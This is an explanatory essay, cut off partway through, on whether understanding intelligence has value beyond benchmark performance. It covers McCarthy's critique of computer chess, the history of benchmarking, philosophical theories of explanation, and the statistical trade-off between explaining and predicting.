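# Whether understanding intelligence has value of its own, apart from benchmark performance

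## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is both the engineering of systems that perform tasks well and the science of how intelligence works in people and machines. Most researchers now measure progress by performance on shared tests called benchmarks. People in the field have long disagreed about whether explaining intelligence has value beyond the better scores it might lead to. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made a complaint about computer chess that illustrates most of the disagreement.

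In the mid-1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on a chess match. He answered that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, meaning that it could do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, a talk in Edmonton during a world championship for chess programs, McCarthy (1989) imagined a critic in 1910 telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to work on elephants, which are far more useful than flies. Morgan could have replied that flies breed a new generation in two weeks, live by the thousand in a bottle and cost little to feed. The point of studying fruit flies or computer chess is what scientists can learn from them, since there is little need for a better version of either.

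By 1989, McCarthy thought computer chess was failing in this role. Its community consisted of "sportsmen and businessmen", who had little reason to publish how their programs worked. He made the point again in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a review in *Science* of a book on Deep Blue, published a month after the IBM computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. They would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

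The review also describes methods that chess programming neglected because of the racing. Early programs discarded unpromising moves before searching further, as people have to, a technique called forward pruning. One early Soviet program could also skip a move analogous to one that had already failed in a parallel position. Programmers dropped both techniques and relied on computer power to examine everything. Human players also split a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse them more or less separately, which the programs of 1997 did not do. McCarthy illustrated this with chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, while the programs would no longer be able to search deeply.

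McCarthy conceded that dropping forward pruning, around 1969, made the programs play better, because the early ones sometimes pruned good moves. The change was right for programmers who wanted to win, but he objected to using winning as the measure. He proposed keeping competition but severely limiting computation in tournaments, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines, so that a program could win only by using computation more efficiently.

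Historians have partly supported McCarthy's view. Ensmenger (2011) concludes in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a social history of the subject, that computer chess "ultimately produced little in terms of fundamental theoretical insights". Ensmenger adds, as McCarthy did not, that the real fruit fly also narrowed its science. Once geneticists had settled on it, research on heredity flourished and embryology was neglected. Chess also had defenders in AI who valued what McCarthy distrusted. The summary of a conference session, *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), lists "accurate measures of progress through competition and ratings" among the reasons for working on it.

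### The Berliner endgame

In his 1989 talk, McCarthy worked through a pawn endgame to show what he thought the racers were missing. The endgame comes from the doctoral thesis of Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Only the two kings and a white pawn on f6 can move, and White wins by capturing a black pawn on e6.

McCarthy says a person solves it roughly like this. White's king should walk around the left of the pawns and take the one on e6. Black's king has to stay close enough to stop the f6 pawn from reaching the far end of the board and becoming a queen, which confines it to eight squares (d7, d8, e8, f7, f8, g8, h7 and h8). None of these squares lets it stop White's king from reaching c5. White then goes to d6 and takes the pawn. A black king on d7 can delay the step to d6, which then takes three moves, and one on f7 can delay the capture, which then takes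 two, but White takes the pawn within ten moves whatever Black tries. The player saves effort on the walk to c5 by checking only that Black's king is still within the eight squares, without tracking its exact square.

Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, had used the position to argue that chess programs needed a global strategy. He expected that a program of the time, which looked about five plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side), would play its king to e3 and miss the plan. Programs had hardly become stronger between 1968 and 1973, which Berliner took as a sign that the standard search-based design was near its limits.

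On the morning before his lecture, McCarthy asked several competitors at the championship to give the position to their programs. All the programs solved it in three to twenty seconds by brute force, which means generating the possible moves, the replies, the replies to those, and so on. They also used transposition tables, which store positions already examined so that the program need not examine them again when a different order of moves reaches them. The tables saved a great deal of work because so few pieces could move.

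The programs found the winning line through faster search, without the global strategy that Berliner had thought necessary. That is enough if the goal is to find the line, but it contributes nothing to explaining how a mind gets there in half a dozen thoughts. McCarthy pointed out that if White's king started on h3, the capture would take fourteen moves rather than ten. This change adds eight plies to the search but makes the problem no harder for a human player.

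He also sketched what an explanation would look like. In an ordinary move tree, each branch is a single move. In his "condensed" trees, one branch can stand for a stretch of play, such as "White walks to c5 while Black stays inside the eight squares". A side branch covers the case where Black leaves those squares and the pawn advances to promotion. He wanted a mathematical theory of how the condensed tree corresponds to the enormous ordinary one, and expected it to clarify what human intelligence does and what AI would have to do.

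This is limited evidence about people, because McCarthy was reporting how the problem looked to him and tested no players. He knew the objection that humans also use brute force but are unaware of the massive parallel processing in their brains. He replied that parallel processing might help a player spot the plan, but that nobody needs it to justify the plan. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a plan with a short justification can still result from a great deal of hidden computation. Only experiments on players could show whether this one does.

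### What a benchmark is

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, measures performance with benchmarks, as computer chess did with tournament results and ratings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a benchmark as having four parts: a problem that specifies what to predict, a fixed dataset split into two portions, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits.

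1. The organisers publish a training set of images, each with its correct digit. Competitors may do whatever they like with it.
2. They set aside other labelled images as test data. A model must not learn from these.
3. Each competitor's model names the digit in every test image, and a metric compares its answers with the labels. For digits the metric is usually accuracy, the share of correct answers.
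4. A leaderboard ranks the models by score.

Written out, the score of a model *f* on *n* test examples is an average of its errors:

error(*f*) = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and ℓ is the penalty, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or thirteen mistakes in ten thousand images, and researchers treat the problem as solved.

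According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a benchmark score supports only a modest conclusion. If the test data are independent of the models, are a random sample from the source of future cases, and are numerous enough, the score estimates how often the model will err on new cases from that source. Any larger conclusion, such as one about progress in machine vision, needs further assumptions that someone has to defend. The ranking of the models may be more useful than their scores. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accuracies on image benchmarks do not carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models largely does. The same essay warns that this stability belongs to an earlier period. Large language models train on huge crawls of the web, and an outside tester can no longer tell whether a model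 has already seen something like the test.

### How benchmarks became the standard

Benchmarking began with a dispute over how well programs could read handwriting. Around 1960, several American laboratories had programs for recognising characters, but each had tested its program only on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. When they reran a rival method on these cards, its accuracy fell from a published 78.4% to 19.6%, according to *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang's (2024) history of benchmarking. Some of the drop may reflect harder handwriting rather than an inflated claim, but nobody could have raised that question without shared data. Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage. One recipient, Bledsoe, trained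 a program on forty of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

This habit became an institution only after AI research lost the trust of a major funder. In the 1960s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The results disappointed, and DARPA cut the funding in the 1970s. When it returned to the field in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne introduced what people later called the common task framework. Research groups competed on the same public data, towards goals that DARPA had defined in advance, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored them on test data it had withheld.

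Few people liked DARPA's evaluations at first. Researchers complained that it was like "being in first grade again", and officials at other agencies doubted that measuring a hopeless technology would improve it. But funders no longer had to take a researcher's word that the work was going well. Laboratories began to score their own systems every hour, and some joined the evaluations without DARPA money. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. They recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

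Academic machine learning also turned to benchmarks around the same time. David Aha, then a graduate student, built an online repository of datasets at the end of the 1980s. Ranking algorithms on held-out data became "core to applied machine learning research for decades to come", according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* gives the programmes two aims, to develop component technology that the Department of Defense could use and to demonstrate it in limited prototypes. DARPA did not set up the framework to find out how minds work, and for its purposes a score was close to what it wanted to know. Scores become a problem if a field keeps using them after taking up a different question, or forgets that it ever had another. Church and Hestness have a similar fear, that the literature is becoming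 one giant leaderboard in which publication depends on numbers and does not require insight.

### Two kinds of value, and value that can lose

Whether that would be a loss depends on what kind of value understanding has. Philosophers distinguish two kinds, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* illustrates with everyday examples. A thing has instrumental value if it brings about something else that is valuable. Money has only this kind, since it is good only for what it can get. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Health is the usual example, though it also has instrumental value because it lets people do other things they care about.

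Unlike final value, instrumental value depends on what a thing brings about. An annual medical check-up is worth having because it catches illness early, so it would lose that value for someone who became immune to every illness a doctor can diagnose. Similarly, if understanding intelligence is good only as a route to better systems, it will lose its value if engineers find a shorter route. A shorter route would not affect any value it has for its own sake.

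Value of either kind can also be outweighed. The encyclopedia's example is a man who goes to hospital with a dislocated shoulder. The doctors repair it, but he catches meningitis in the waiting room and suffers brain damage. The repaired shoulder still counts in favour of the visit, though the visit was a disaster overall. Philosophers call this kind of value *pro tanto*, "to that extent". Almost everything people care about has only this kind of value, and there is no obvious reason why understanding should be an exception.

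### Three claims

With these distinctions in hand, the view that "understanding matters, not just benchmarks" comes apart into three claims:

- **Final value:** understanding intelligence is good for its own sake.
- **Instrumental value:** understanding intelligence is good because of what it brings about, such as better or safer systems.
- **Priority:** AI research should put understanding ahead of scores.

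People who make one of these three claims often go on to assume another, but none of the claims entails either of the others. Someone might want to know how intelligence works, as many people want to know how the universe began, and consider that knowledge good in itself while expecting no practical benefit from it. She may still want laboratories to concentrate on raising benchmark scores for the next ten years, because higher scores go with systems that help doctors, and she puts patients before curiosity. She accepts the claim about final value and rejects the other two. Her position is consistent because she thinks the value of understanding can be outweighed.

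An engineer might value understanding intelligence only because it helps him fix things. Whether it should come first then depends on how useful another year of explaining intelligence would be compared with another year of improving benchmark scores. If he thinks the benchmark work would be more useful, he will deny that understanding should come first while agreeing that it is useful.

Someone could also put explanation ahead of scores without thinking it has either kind of value, though this position sounds stranger. She might think that explaining things is a scientist's job, so anyone who accepts a post in science owes explanations, whatever good they do. Or she might have a low opinion of scores. The position paper *Position* (2026) argues that ideas, rather than "a marginal leaderboard gain", should be the unit of scientific value in machine learning. Much of its case rests on problems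 with scores. Which model wins often depends on the choice of test set, and random variation between training runs can swamp the reported gains. One can accept all of that with no opinion about the worth of understanding. But these problems don't establish that explanation should come first, because they are also a reason to build better tests. An advocate of explanation still has to show why the effort should go to explanation instead.

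McCarthy's fruit-fly comparison makes chess an instrument for understanding intelligence, but leaves open what the understanding is for. When he argued for research money, he appealed to usefulness. In 1971 DARPA cancelled a robotics project because nobody could promise quick results. McCarthy observed in 1989 that people still used papers from the project's last two years, including in applied work, but not what the same researchers published after DARPA had moved them to another field. He concluded that applications need basic research. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, he described chess programs as "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and expected that a better grasp of the missing mechanisms would let people build programs that play at human level. Both arguments give understanding instrumental value. His proposal to limit computation in tournaments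 also gives it a form of priority, at least in chess. He seems to take its final value for granted, and doesn't argue for it in either the talk or the review.

Deep Blue's victory showed that programmers could reach the top of chess without the mechanisms McCarthy cared about. It has no bearing on whether those mechanisms are worth knowing for their own sake. It also doesn't show that they would be useless for harder problems, such as the board game Go, which was McCarthy's own example.

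### Understanding what?

"Understanding intelligence" can mean understanding intelligence in general, including human minds, such as what planning is or how a player sees that a hundred different king moves make no difference. It can also mean understanding a particular system well enough to say why it gave a certain answer. McCarthy (1989) wanted the general kind. He had little need to ask for the other, because the people who wrote the chess programs of his day understood them, though they learned little about minds from them. His paper, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, lists the ingredients of the strong programs, most of which dated from the 1950s and 1960s.

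The builders of a neural network write the training procedure, which then adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the network's outputs are right. Nobody writes the steps by which the finished network gets from a question to an answer, and its own makers may be unable to describe them. In 2019 Church and Hestness noted, with some irony, that the field had come to regard this as a feature, since machine learning was now so powerful and so opaque that it was "no longer necessary (or even relevant)" to discuss how it works. Research that studies networks to try to recover these steps has since become its own field, mechanistic interpretability.

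The three claims do not look equally plausible for both objects. The idea that knowing how intelligence works is good in itself is at least familiar, like the same idea about heredity. It is much less obvious that knowing the inner workings of one company's model is good in itself, when the company may replace that model within months. The claim about usefulness seems more plausible for the particular model. A hospital that relies on a model can immediately use knowledge of why it fails, but may have no use for a general theory of mind.

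An advocate can try to connect benchmark performance with understanding intelligence by treating the trained network as a new fruit fly, which researchers can open up, alter and copy at will to learn about intelligence in general. But Morgan's flies were informative about other animals because flies and other animals inherit traits in largely the same way. For the analogy to hold, trained networks would need to have enough in common with human minds. Whether they do is an empirical question that similar performance cannot answer. The chess programs in Edmonton, for example, also found White's win, but if McCarthy was right about human players, they found it in a way that no human player would.

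## What counts as an explanation

The chess programs in Edmonton found White's winning line, but McCarthy complained that nobody could learn from them how a mind finds it. Whether his complaint is fair depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers have debated the modern form of that question since Carl Hempel took it up in the 1940s, and they have not agreed on a single theory. Five accounts matter for the dispute over benchmarks. McCarthy's pawn endgame is a good test case for them because it is small and because people and programs both solve it, apparently in different ways.

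### Laws, and a flagpole

Hempel thought that explaining an event meant deducing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he required that the explaining statements be true, that the event follow from them logically, and that at least one of them state a law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, Newton's laws, together with the masses of Mars and the sun and their present positions and velocities, entail where Mars will be next year. The deduction explains Mars's position by showing that an informed observer would have expected it. When the laws give only probabilities, as with recovery from an infection after penicillin, Hempel required only that the explanation show the event was very likely.

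Hempel also had to distinguish laws from generalizations that are true by accident. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, and it helps explain why a particular gas expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be just as true, but it doesn't explain why any of them is bald. He never found a general statement of the difference that satisfied him.

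On these terms, an explanation of intelligence would include laws that entail a person's answer to a problem, or at least make it likely. Psychology has few generalisations that strict. Biology has the same problem, since even Mendel's law of segregation has exceptions. Computer programs raise the opposite problem, because their behaviour is very easy to deduce. A game-playing program's code and the position on the board entail its move. If code can count as laws, a complete printout of a brute-force search is a complete explanation of the program's move.

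That seems too easy, and Hempel's critics showed that deduction is too easy in general. From the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, one can deduce the length of the pole's shadow:

shadow = height / tan(angle)

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the pole's height seems to explain the shadow's length. The same equation also gives the pole's height from the shadow's length. This second deduction meets all of Hempel's conditions, but nobody thinks a pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. The philosopher Wesley Salmon added the case of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not, but the pills are not the reason.

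The flagpole example applies to benchmarks. Suppose a test were so good that a model's score depended only on its ability. Anyone could then infer the ability from the score, as they can infer the pole's height from its shadow, but the score would not explain the ability. The case of Jones applies to the printout, which contains many variations that made no difference to the program's choice.

### Changing one thing at a time

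The obvious reason these explanations fail is that the shadow does not cause the pole's height and the pills do not cause Jones's failure to get pregnant. Hempel could not simply require explanations to cite causes, because he thought the idea of a cause itself needed explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out James Woodward's theory, which ties causes to experiments.

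In Woodward's sense, an intervention on a factor *C* is a manipulation that can affect an outcome *E* only through *C*. A randomised experiment is the standard example. *C* causes *E* if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E* or the probabilities of its values. To explain why *E* has its actual value, we need a causal generalisation *E* = *f*(*C*) and the actual value of *C*, which together imply that value. This is close to Hempel's account, but Woodward also requires the generalisation to give the right value of *E* for other values of *C*, so that we can use it to answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

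Lengthening the pole lengthens its shadow, but washing out the end of the shadow with a floodlight doesn't change the pole's height. If Jones stops taking his pills, he still doesn't get pregnant. Woodward's condition gives the right result in each case.

Berliner expected a chess program that looked about five plies ahead to miss the winning plan, and the faster programs of 1989 found it. If he was right about the slower program, search depth helps to explain the move, while the colour of the pieces on the screen does not. If White's king starts on h3 instead, a program has to search eight plies deeper, but McCarthy's account of people implies that a person should find the problem no harder. Moving the king is an intervention, and its effect could be measured by timing programs and players on both positions. If the programs slowed down and the players did not, the same winning line would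 have one explanation for the programs and another for the players.

Woodward's account also ranks explanations, counting one as better if it holds under a wider range of changes. Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to its pull, fails once the spring stretches too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds under a much wider range of changes, although it too fails where the effects of relativity become large. An account of intelligence that was correct only for the questions in one test set would hold under a very narrow range of changes, so it would be a poor explanation.

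### Parts and what they do

A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Woodward's conditions allow a scientist to stop there, with a true but shallow explanation. The philosophers known as new mechanists want the scientist to go on and find out how the drug works. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities engaged in activities, organised so that they produce some regular result. The usual example is the nerve impulse, which is explained by describing the cell membrane, the channels in it, the charged atoms on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close.

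A chess program is easy to explain in this style. One part generates moves, another evaluates positions, a table stores the positions already examined, and a programmer can say in what order they run. McCarthy's account of the human player gives the steps in order but does not identify what in the player's brain carries them out. Craver calls an account with gaps like this a "mechanism sketch". He applied the term even to Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, because it included the opening and closing of ion channels but not the molecular machinery that opens and closes them.

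Other philosophers think that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Someone who traced the path of every molecule in an expanding gas would have accounted for its final pressure, but the list of paths would omit the fact that a huge number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. That fact seems to belong in the explanation, and a short description in terms of temperature, volume and pressure captures it. This disagreement matters for neural networks. If more detail always made an explanation better, a network's makers would have the best one as soon as training ended, because they would have every numerical setting in the network, which is the equivalent of the list of molecular paths.

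### One pattern for many cases

Philip Kitcher proposed that scientists explain by unifying, which means deriving as many different facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. The patterns must also restrict what can go into them, since a pattern loose enough to fit anything would unify everything trivially. On this view, Newton's achievement was to cover falling objects and orbiting planets with one set of laws.

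Kitcher had an ingenious answer to the flagpole problem. People already explain an object's size by how it came into being and what has happened to it since, and this pattern covers poles, mountains, stars and animals. If they also explained sizes by shadows, they would have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If they explained sizes only by shadows, they would lose most of their conclusions, because many objects cast no usable shadow. Kitcher could therefore reject explanations by shadows without appealing to causes.

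The unification account of explanation doesn't work in every case. Barnes pointed out in 1992 that an astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive the future positions of the planets from their present ones, or the present positions from the future ones, with the same kinds of premise. The two sets of derivations are equally unified, yet people ordinarily take the present to explain the future and not the reverse. Unification seems to be a common feature of good explanations, but it cannot be all there is to them.

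This standard is ambitious for intelligence, because the same few patterns would have to explain how someone plays an endgame, follows a conversation and finds the way home. A separate explanation for each benchmark would not meet it, however good each one was. But the standard does not automatically favour McCarthy. "It searched every line to a certain depth and picked the best" covers every move by every brute-force program, in chess and in other board games. That is hard to beat as an explanation of the programs, though if McCarthy was right about human players, it does not explain how they play.

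Some AI researchers now use these theories to guide system design. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) treats the philosophers' accounts as complementary. It defines a mechanism as a pair (*V*, *f*), where *V* is some entities with their properties and *f* is the way those entities change. A law of physics then counts as a mechanism of exceptionally wide scope. The paper borrows from Kitcher the aim of covering the most observations with the fewest mechanisms, and it proposes AI systems that store what they learn in this form. It offers no evidence that a system built this way would explain more.

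### Hard to vary

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, holds that a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. His book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which an online *Book Review* summarises, traces all progress to the search for such explanations. *Hard-to-Vary Explanations*, an online note, repeats his example. The Greeks explained winter by a bargain among the gods over Persephone, but a different god or bargain would have explained it just as well. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, and it would no longer account for the seasons if the tilt were replaced with something else.

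McCarthy's account of the endgame does well on this test. It limits Black's king to eight squares because those are the squares from which the king can still catch the pawn, and adding another would break the argument. Saying that the program "has a feel for king moves" does badly, because that would be consistent with any move the program made.

Deutsch offers no way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary. A commenter on *the worldview of david deutsch*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this criterion a form of Occam's razor that is more subjective than measuring the length of a computer program. The commenter adds that neither measure shows why a simpler theory should be true. Both points seem fair.

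In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) applies the criterion to experiments and argues that a result can refute a theory without contradicting its predictions. For example, no result could contradict a theory on which everything possible happens. But suppose a rival theory explains why one particular result should occur, and it does. The first theory is then a bad explanation compared with its rival, and Deutsch counts it as refuted, provided that experimental error would also be a bad explanation of the result. The argument applies only to theories that try to explain something.

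If Deutsch is right, anyone who checks theories only for false predictions will miss some of what the evidence shows. A statistician could reply that a good scoring rule also penalises a theory for spreading probability over many outcomes. That is true of theories that assign probabilities, but the rule can't score a theory that merely allows every outcome.

### Understanding, and the feeling of it

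An explanation can exist without anyone understanding it, since understanding is a person's grasp of the explanation. Hempel was suspicious of bringing understanding into the theory of explanation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes his reason, which is that an answer can resolve someone's perplexity and still be worthless as science, as some conspiracy theories are, while a correct explanation can fail to satisfy its audience. Hempel wanted an explanation to be "capable of objective test".

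Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge has a psychological side too, since nobody can know what they do not believe, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Reservations persisted, and the encyclopedia counts J. D. Trout's (2002) among them. In 2004 Henk de Regt took Friedman's reply further by separating understanding from the "aha!" feeling, since a person can have either without the other. People show understanding by what they can do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and can predict how changing one part will affect the others. Here, Woodward's what-if questions serve as a test of a person's understanding.

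The psychologist Frank Keil has found good reason to distrust the feeling of understanding. People often believe they know how a helicopter takes off or how pedals move a bicycle, and turn out to be badly wrong. The risk is greater for someone studying intelligence, because introspection readily suggests an explanation, as it did for McCarthy with the endgame.

Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding is anything more than knowing a correct explanation. Kareem Khalifa thinks it is not. Bradford Skow objects that someone can know that the litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it turned red. Stephen Grimm worries that this standard is too demanding. A cook who knows that his eyes are watering because he is chopping onions understands why they are watering, though most cooks know nothing about the chemistry. It seems best to treat understanding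 as a matter of degree. The cook can say what would happen if he stopped chopping, but he can't predict the effect of a chemically different onion, which a chemist perhaps could.

### Handshakes and spelling

The computer scientist Peter Norvig illustrates these distinctions with two small numerical examples in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, an essay defending statistical models of language against the linguist Noam Chomsky.

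When the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice present shakes hands with every other. There are nine justices. How many handshakes take place if *n* of them attend? Norvig gives three answers:

- Each of the *n* justices shakes *n* − 1 hands. That counts every handshake twice, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2.
- Rank the justices by seniority and count, for each one, only the handshakes with more junior colleagues. Then add these up.
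- Look it up. For 0 to 9 justices the numbers are 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36.

Norvig points out that the formula, the count by seniority and the table are the same function for every case that can arise. All three would get full marks on a benchmark made up of those ten cases. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula and the count by seniority would both give 45, but the table would have no entry.

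It would be a mistake to credit this to the formula as a piece of algebra. Here is another one:

*h* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − 9)/10!

For every *n* from 0 to 9, one of the factors in the second term is zero, so the term vanishes and the formula matches the table. For ten justices the second term equals 1, and the formula gives 46. No record of past handshakes at the Court could show whether 45 or 46 is right. We know it is 45 because each justice shakes hands with each of the others, which is the reason behind the first formula. That reason also applies to cases that neither formula covers. If two of the ten have quarrelled and avoid each other, there will be 44 handshakes.

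The spelling example starts from a rule that English-speaking children learn, "I before E except after C". Norvig checked it against a trillion words of English text. About 0.0177 of the words contain "ie" and 0.0046 contain "ei", so the plain rule "I before E" is right in this share of cases:

0.0177 / (0.0177 + 0.0046) = 0.793

To score the full rule he separated out the words in which the pair follows a *c*. Of all words, 0.0005 contain "cei", as the exception requires, and 0.0014 contain "cie", as in "science", "society" and "ancient". With any other letter in front, the shares are 0.0163 for "ie" and 0.0041 for "ei". The full rule is right about "cei" and about "ie" after other letters:

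(0.0005 + 0.0163) / (0.0005 + 0.0163 + 0.0014 + 0.0041) = 0.753

The exception in "i before e, except after c" makes the rule less accurate. The rule sounds like hard-won knowledge about English, and children have recited it for generations, so it is a good example of a feeling of understanding that a simple count of words dispels.

The count showed that the rule was a bad explanation, but it does not provide a better one. Norvig suggests that a larger statistical model, with probabilities for every four-letter sequence, could be ten times as accurate and still give no concise insight into how English spelling works. He thinks a model would need to include sounds, syllables and the language each word came from to give that insight. In "science", for instance, the *i* and the *e* belong to different syllables, which the rule ignores.

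### When the false model predicts better

One might still hope that the two go together in the long run, so that whoever finds the best predictor will have found the truth. The statistician Galit Shmueli explains why this need not happen. According to Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

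A model's prediction error comes from noise, bias and variance. Noise is the variation that no model could predict. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form. Variance comes from fitting the model to a limited sample, since another sample would have produced a somewhat different fit. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict tries to make the total error small and may accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

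Suppose that an outcome really depends on two things:

*y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + noise

Suppose the noise has variance σ², and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher with *n* cases can fit the true model, or drop *x*₂ and fit a model she knows is false.

1. If she drops *x*₂, each prediction misses the amount β₂*x*₂. The average square of that is β₂², because *x*₂ has variance 1.
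2. If she keeps *x*₂, she has to estimate β₂ from her data. The estimate has variance σ²/*n*, and this adds σ²/*n* to the average error.
3. Everything else in the two models costs the same, so the false model predicts better whenever β₂² < σ²/*n*.

Take β₂ = 0.1, σ² = 1 and 25 cases. Leaving *x*₂ out costs 0.01 and keeping it costs 1/25, or 0.04. The false model predicts better. With more data the comparison changes:

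| Cases | Error added by keeping *x*₂ | Error added by dropping *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The two models predict equally well at 100 cases, and with more data the true one predicts better, because the error from estimating β₂ shrinks towards zero while the error from leaving *x*₂ out stays the same. The true model can need many more cases to catch up if the predictors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, *x*₁ can stand in for most of what *x*₂ contributes, and by Shmueli's general inequality the two models predict equally well at about 526 cases.

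Large datasets therefore weaken this argument. But even with a large dataset, the best predictor may not be the true model, because the true model may not be among the candidates. Two models can also compute the same function in different ways, as the handshake formula and the table do.

The false model also gives a wrong answer to Woodward's kind of question, because it implies that raising *x*₂ would do nothing, when each unit would raise the outcome by 0.1. With 25 cases, the true model is not much use either. It includes the right factors but doesn't reliably show how much they matter. Its estimate of β₂ has a standard error of 0.2, twice the true value, so if the noise is normally distributed, the estimate will have the wrong sign about three times in ten.

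Some falsehoods in a model don't count against it as an explanation. The ideal gas law ignores the long-range forces between molecules, and Michael Strevens argues that this helps people understand gases, because the forces make no difference to the behaviour in question. Dropping *x*₂, however, leaves out a variable that does make a difference, though the difference is too small to estimate well from 25 cases.

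Researchers may even choose different variables depending on whether they want to explain or predict. In the online auction studies Shmueli compares, economists who wanted to know what determines a coin's final price left out the number of bidders, because the bidders' own decisions determine that number. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction should include how many people have bid so far.

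### Why explanations still have to predict

An explanation still has to make predictions. The psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall (2017) argue that, by neglecting prediction, their own field has produced intricate theories of mental mechanisms with little or unknown ability to predict what people will do. The usual evidence for such a theory is that a statistical model fits the data the researchers collected. Yarkoni and Westfall show that a model can fit those data well and still predict poorly for new people. In one example, they use 50 people and 20 uncorrelated predictors, each with a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome. On average, the fitted model appears to account for 45% of the variation in the outcome, while the true figure is 7%. When the fitted model is applied to new people, it accounts for 2%.

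A model with enough free parameters will fit noise, and so will a researcher who tries several analyses and reports the one that worked. Predicting new data is the standard protection against both. Yarkoni and Westfall want psychologists to shift effort from explanation towards prediction, and they expect better explanations to result. Their claim is that prediction is useful for finding explanations, so someone who values explanation above everything else could accept it.

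Prediction can also show how much is left to explain. Shmueli suggests comparing an explanatory model with the most accurate predictor available, whether or not anyone can interpret that predictor. If the explanatory model predicts nearly as well, there may be little more to find. If it does far worse, the data contain regularities that the theory has missed. Researchers can use benchmark scores to make this comparison.

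This demand is in tension with the arithmetic of the false model. With 25 cases the true model predicts worse than the false one, so predicting worse cannot be enough to refute an explanation. More data would help, and so would an experiment. Yarkoni and Westfall still regard well-designed randomised experiments as the gold standard for conclusions about causes. Suppose the researcher sets *x*₂ to 5 or −5 in each of her 25 cases instead of waiting for it to vary by itself. Estimating β₂ still adds 0.04 to the prediction error, but ignoring *x*₂ now adds 0.01 × 25, or 0.25, so the true model predicts clearly better with no more data than before. This result depends on the relationship still holding that far from the usual values. Hooke's law, for example, fails once a spring is stretched too far.

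## The case for making explanation the aim of AI research

A researcher can accept that explanations have to predict and still treat prediction as a check on her work rather than its purpose. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who moved to MIT's AI laboratory in the 1970s, wanted AI to work this way. He came to this view after becoming disappointed with his own theory of the cerebellum. In 1969 he had proposed that it is a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million cells of one type can learn more than 200 patterns. Evidence for the theory slowly accumulated. But in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982), the first chapter of his book *Vision*, he wrote that even if the theory was correct, it did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. Physiologists recording from single brain cells had likewise found cells that responded to the sight of a hand, but they still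 could not write a program to recognise hands.

### The cash register

Marr thought these accounts described the machinery but not its task. He held that understanding an information-processing machine requires explaining it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

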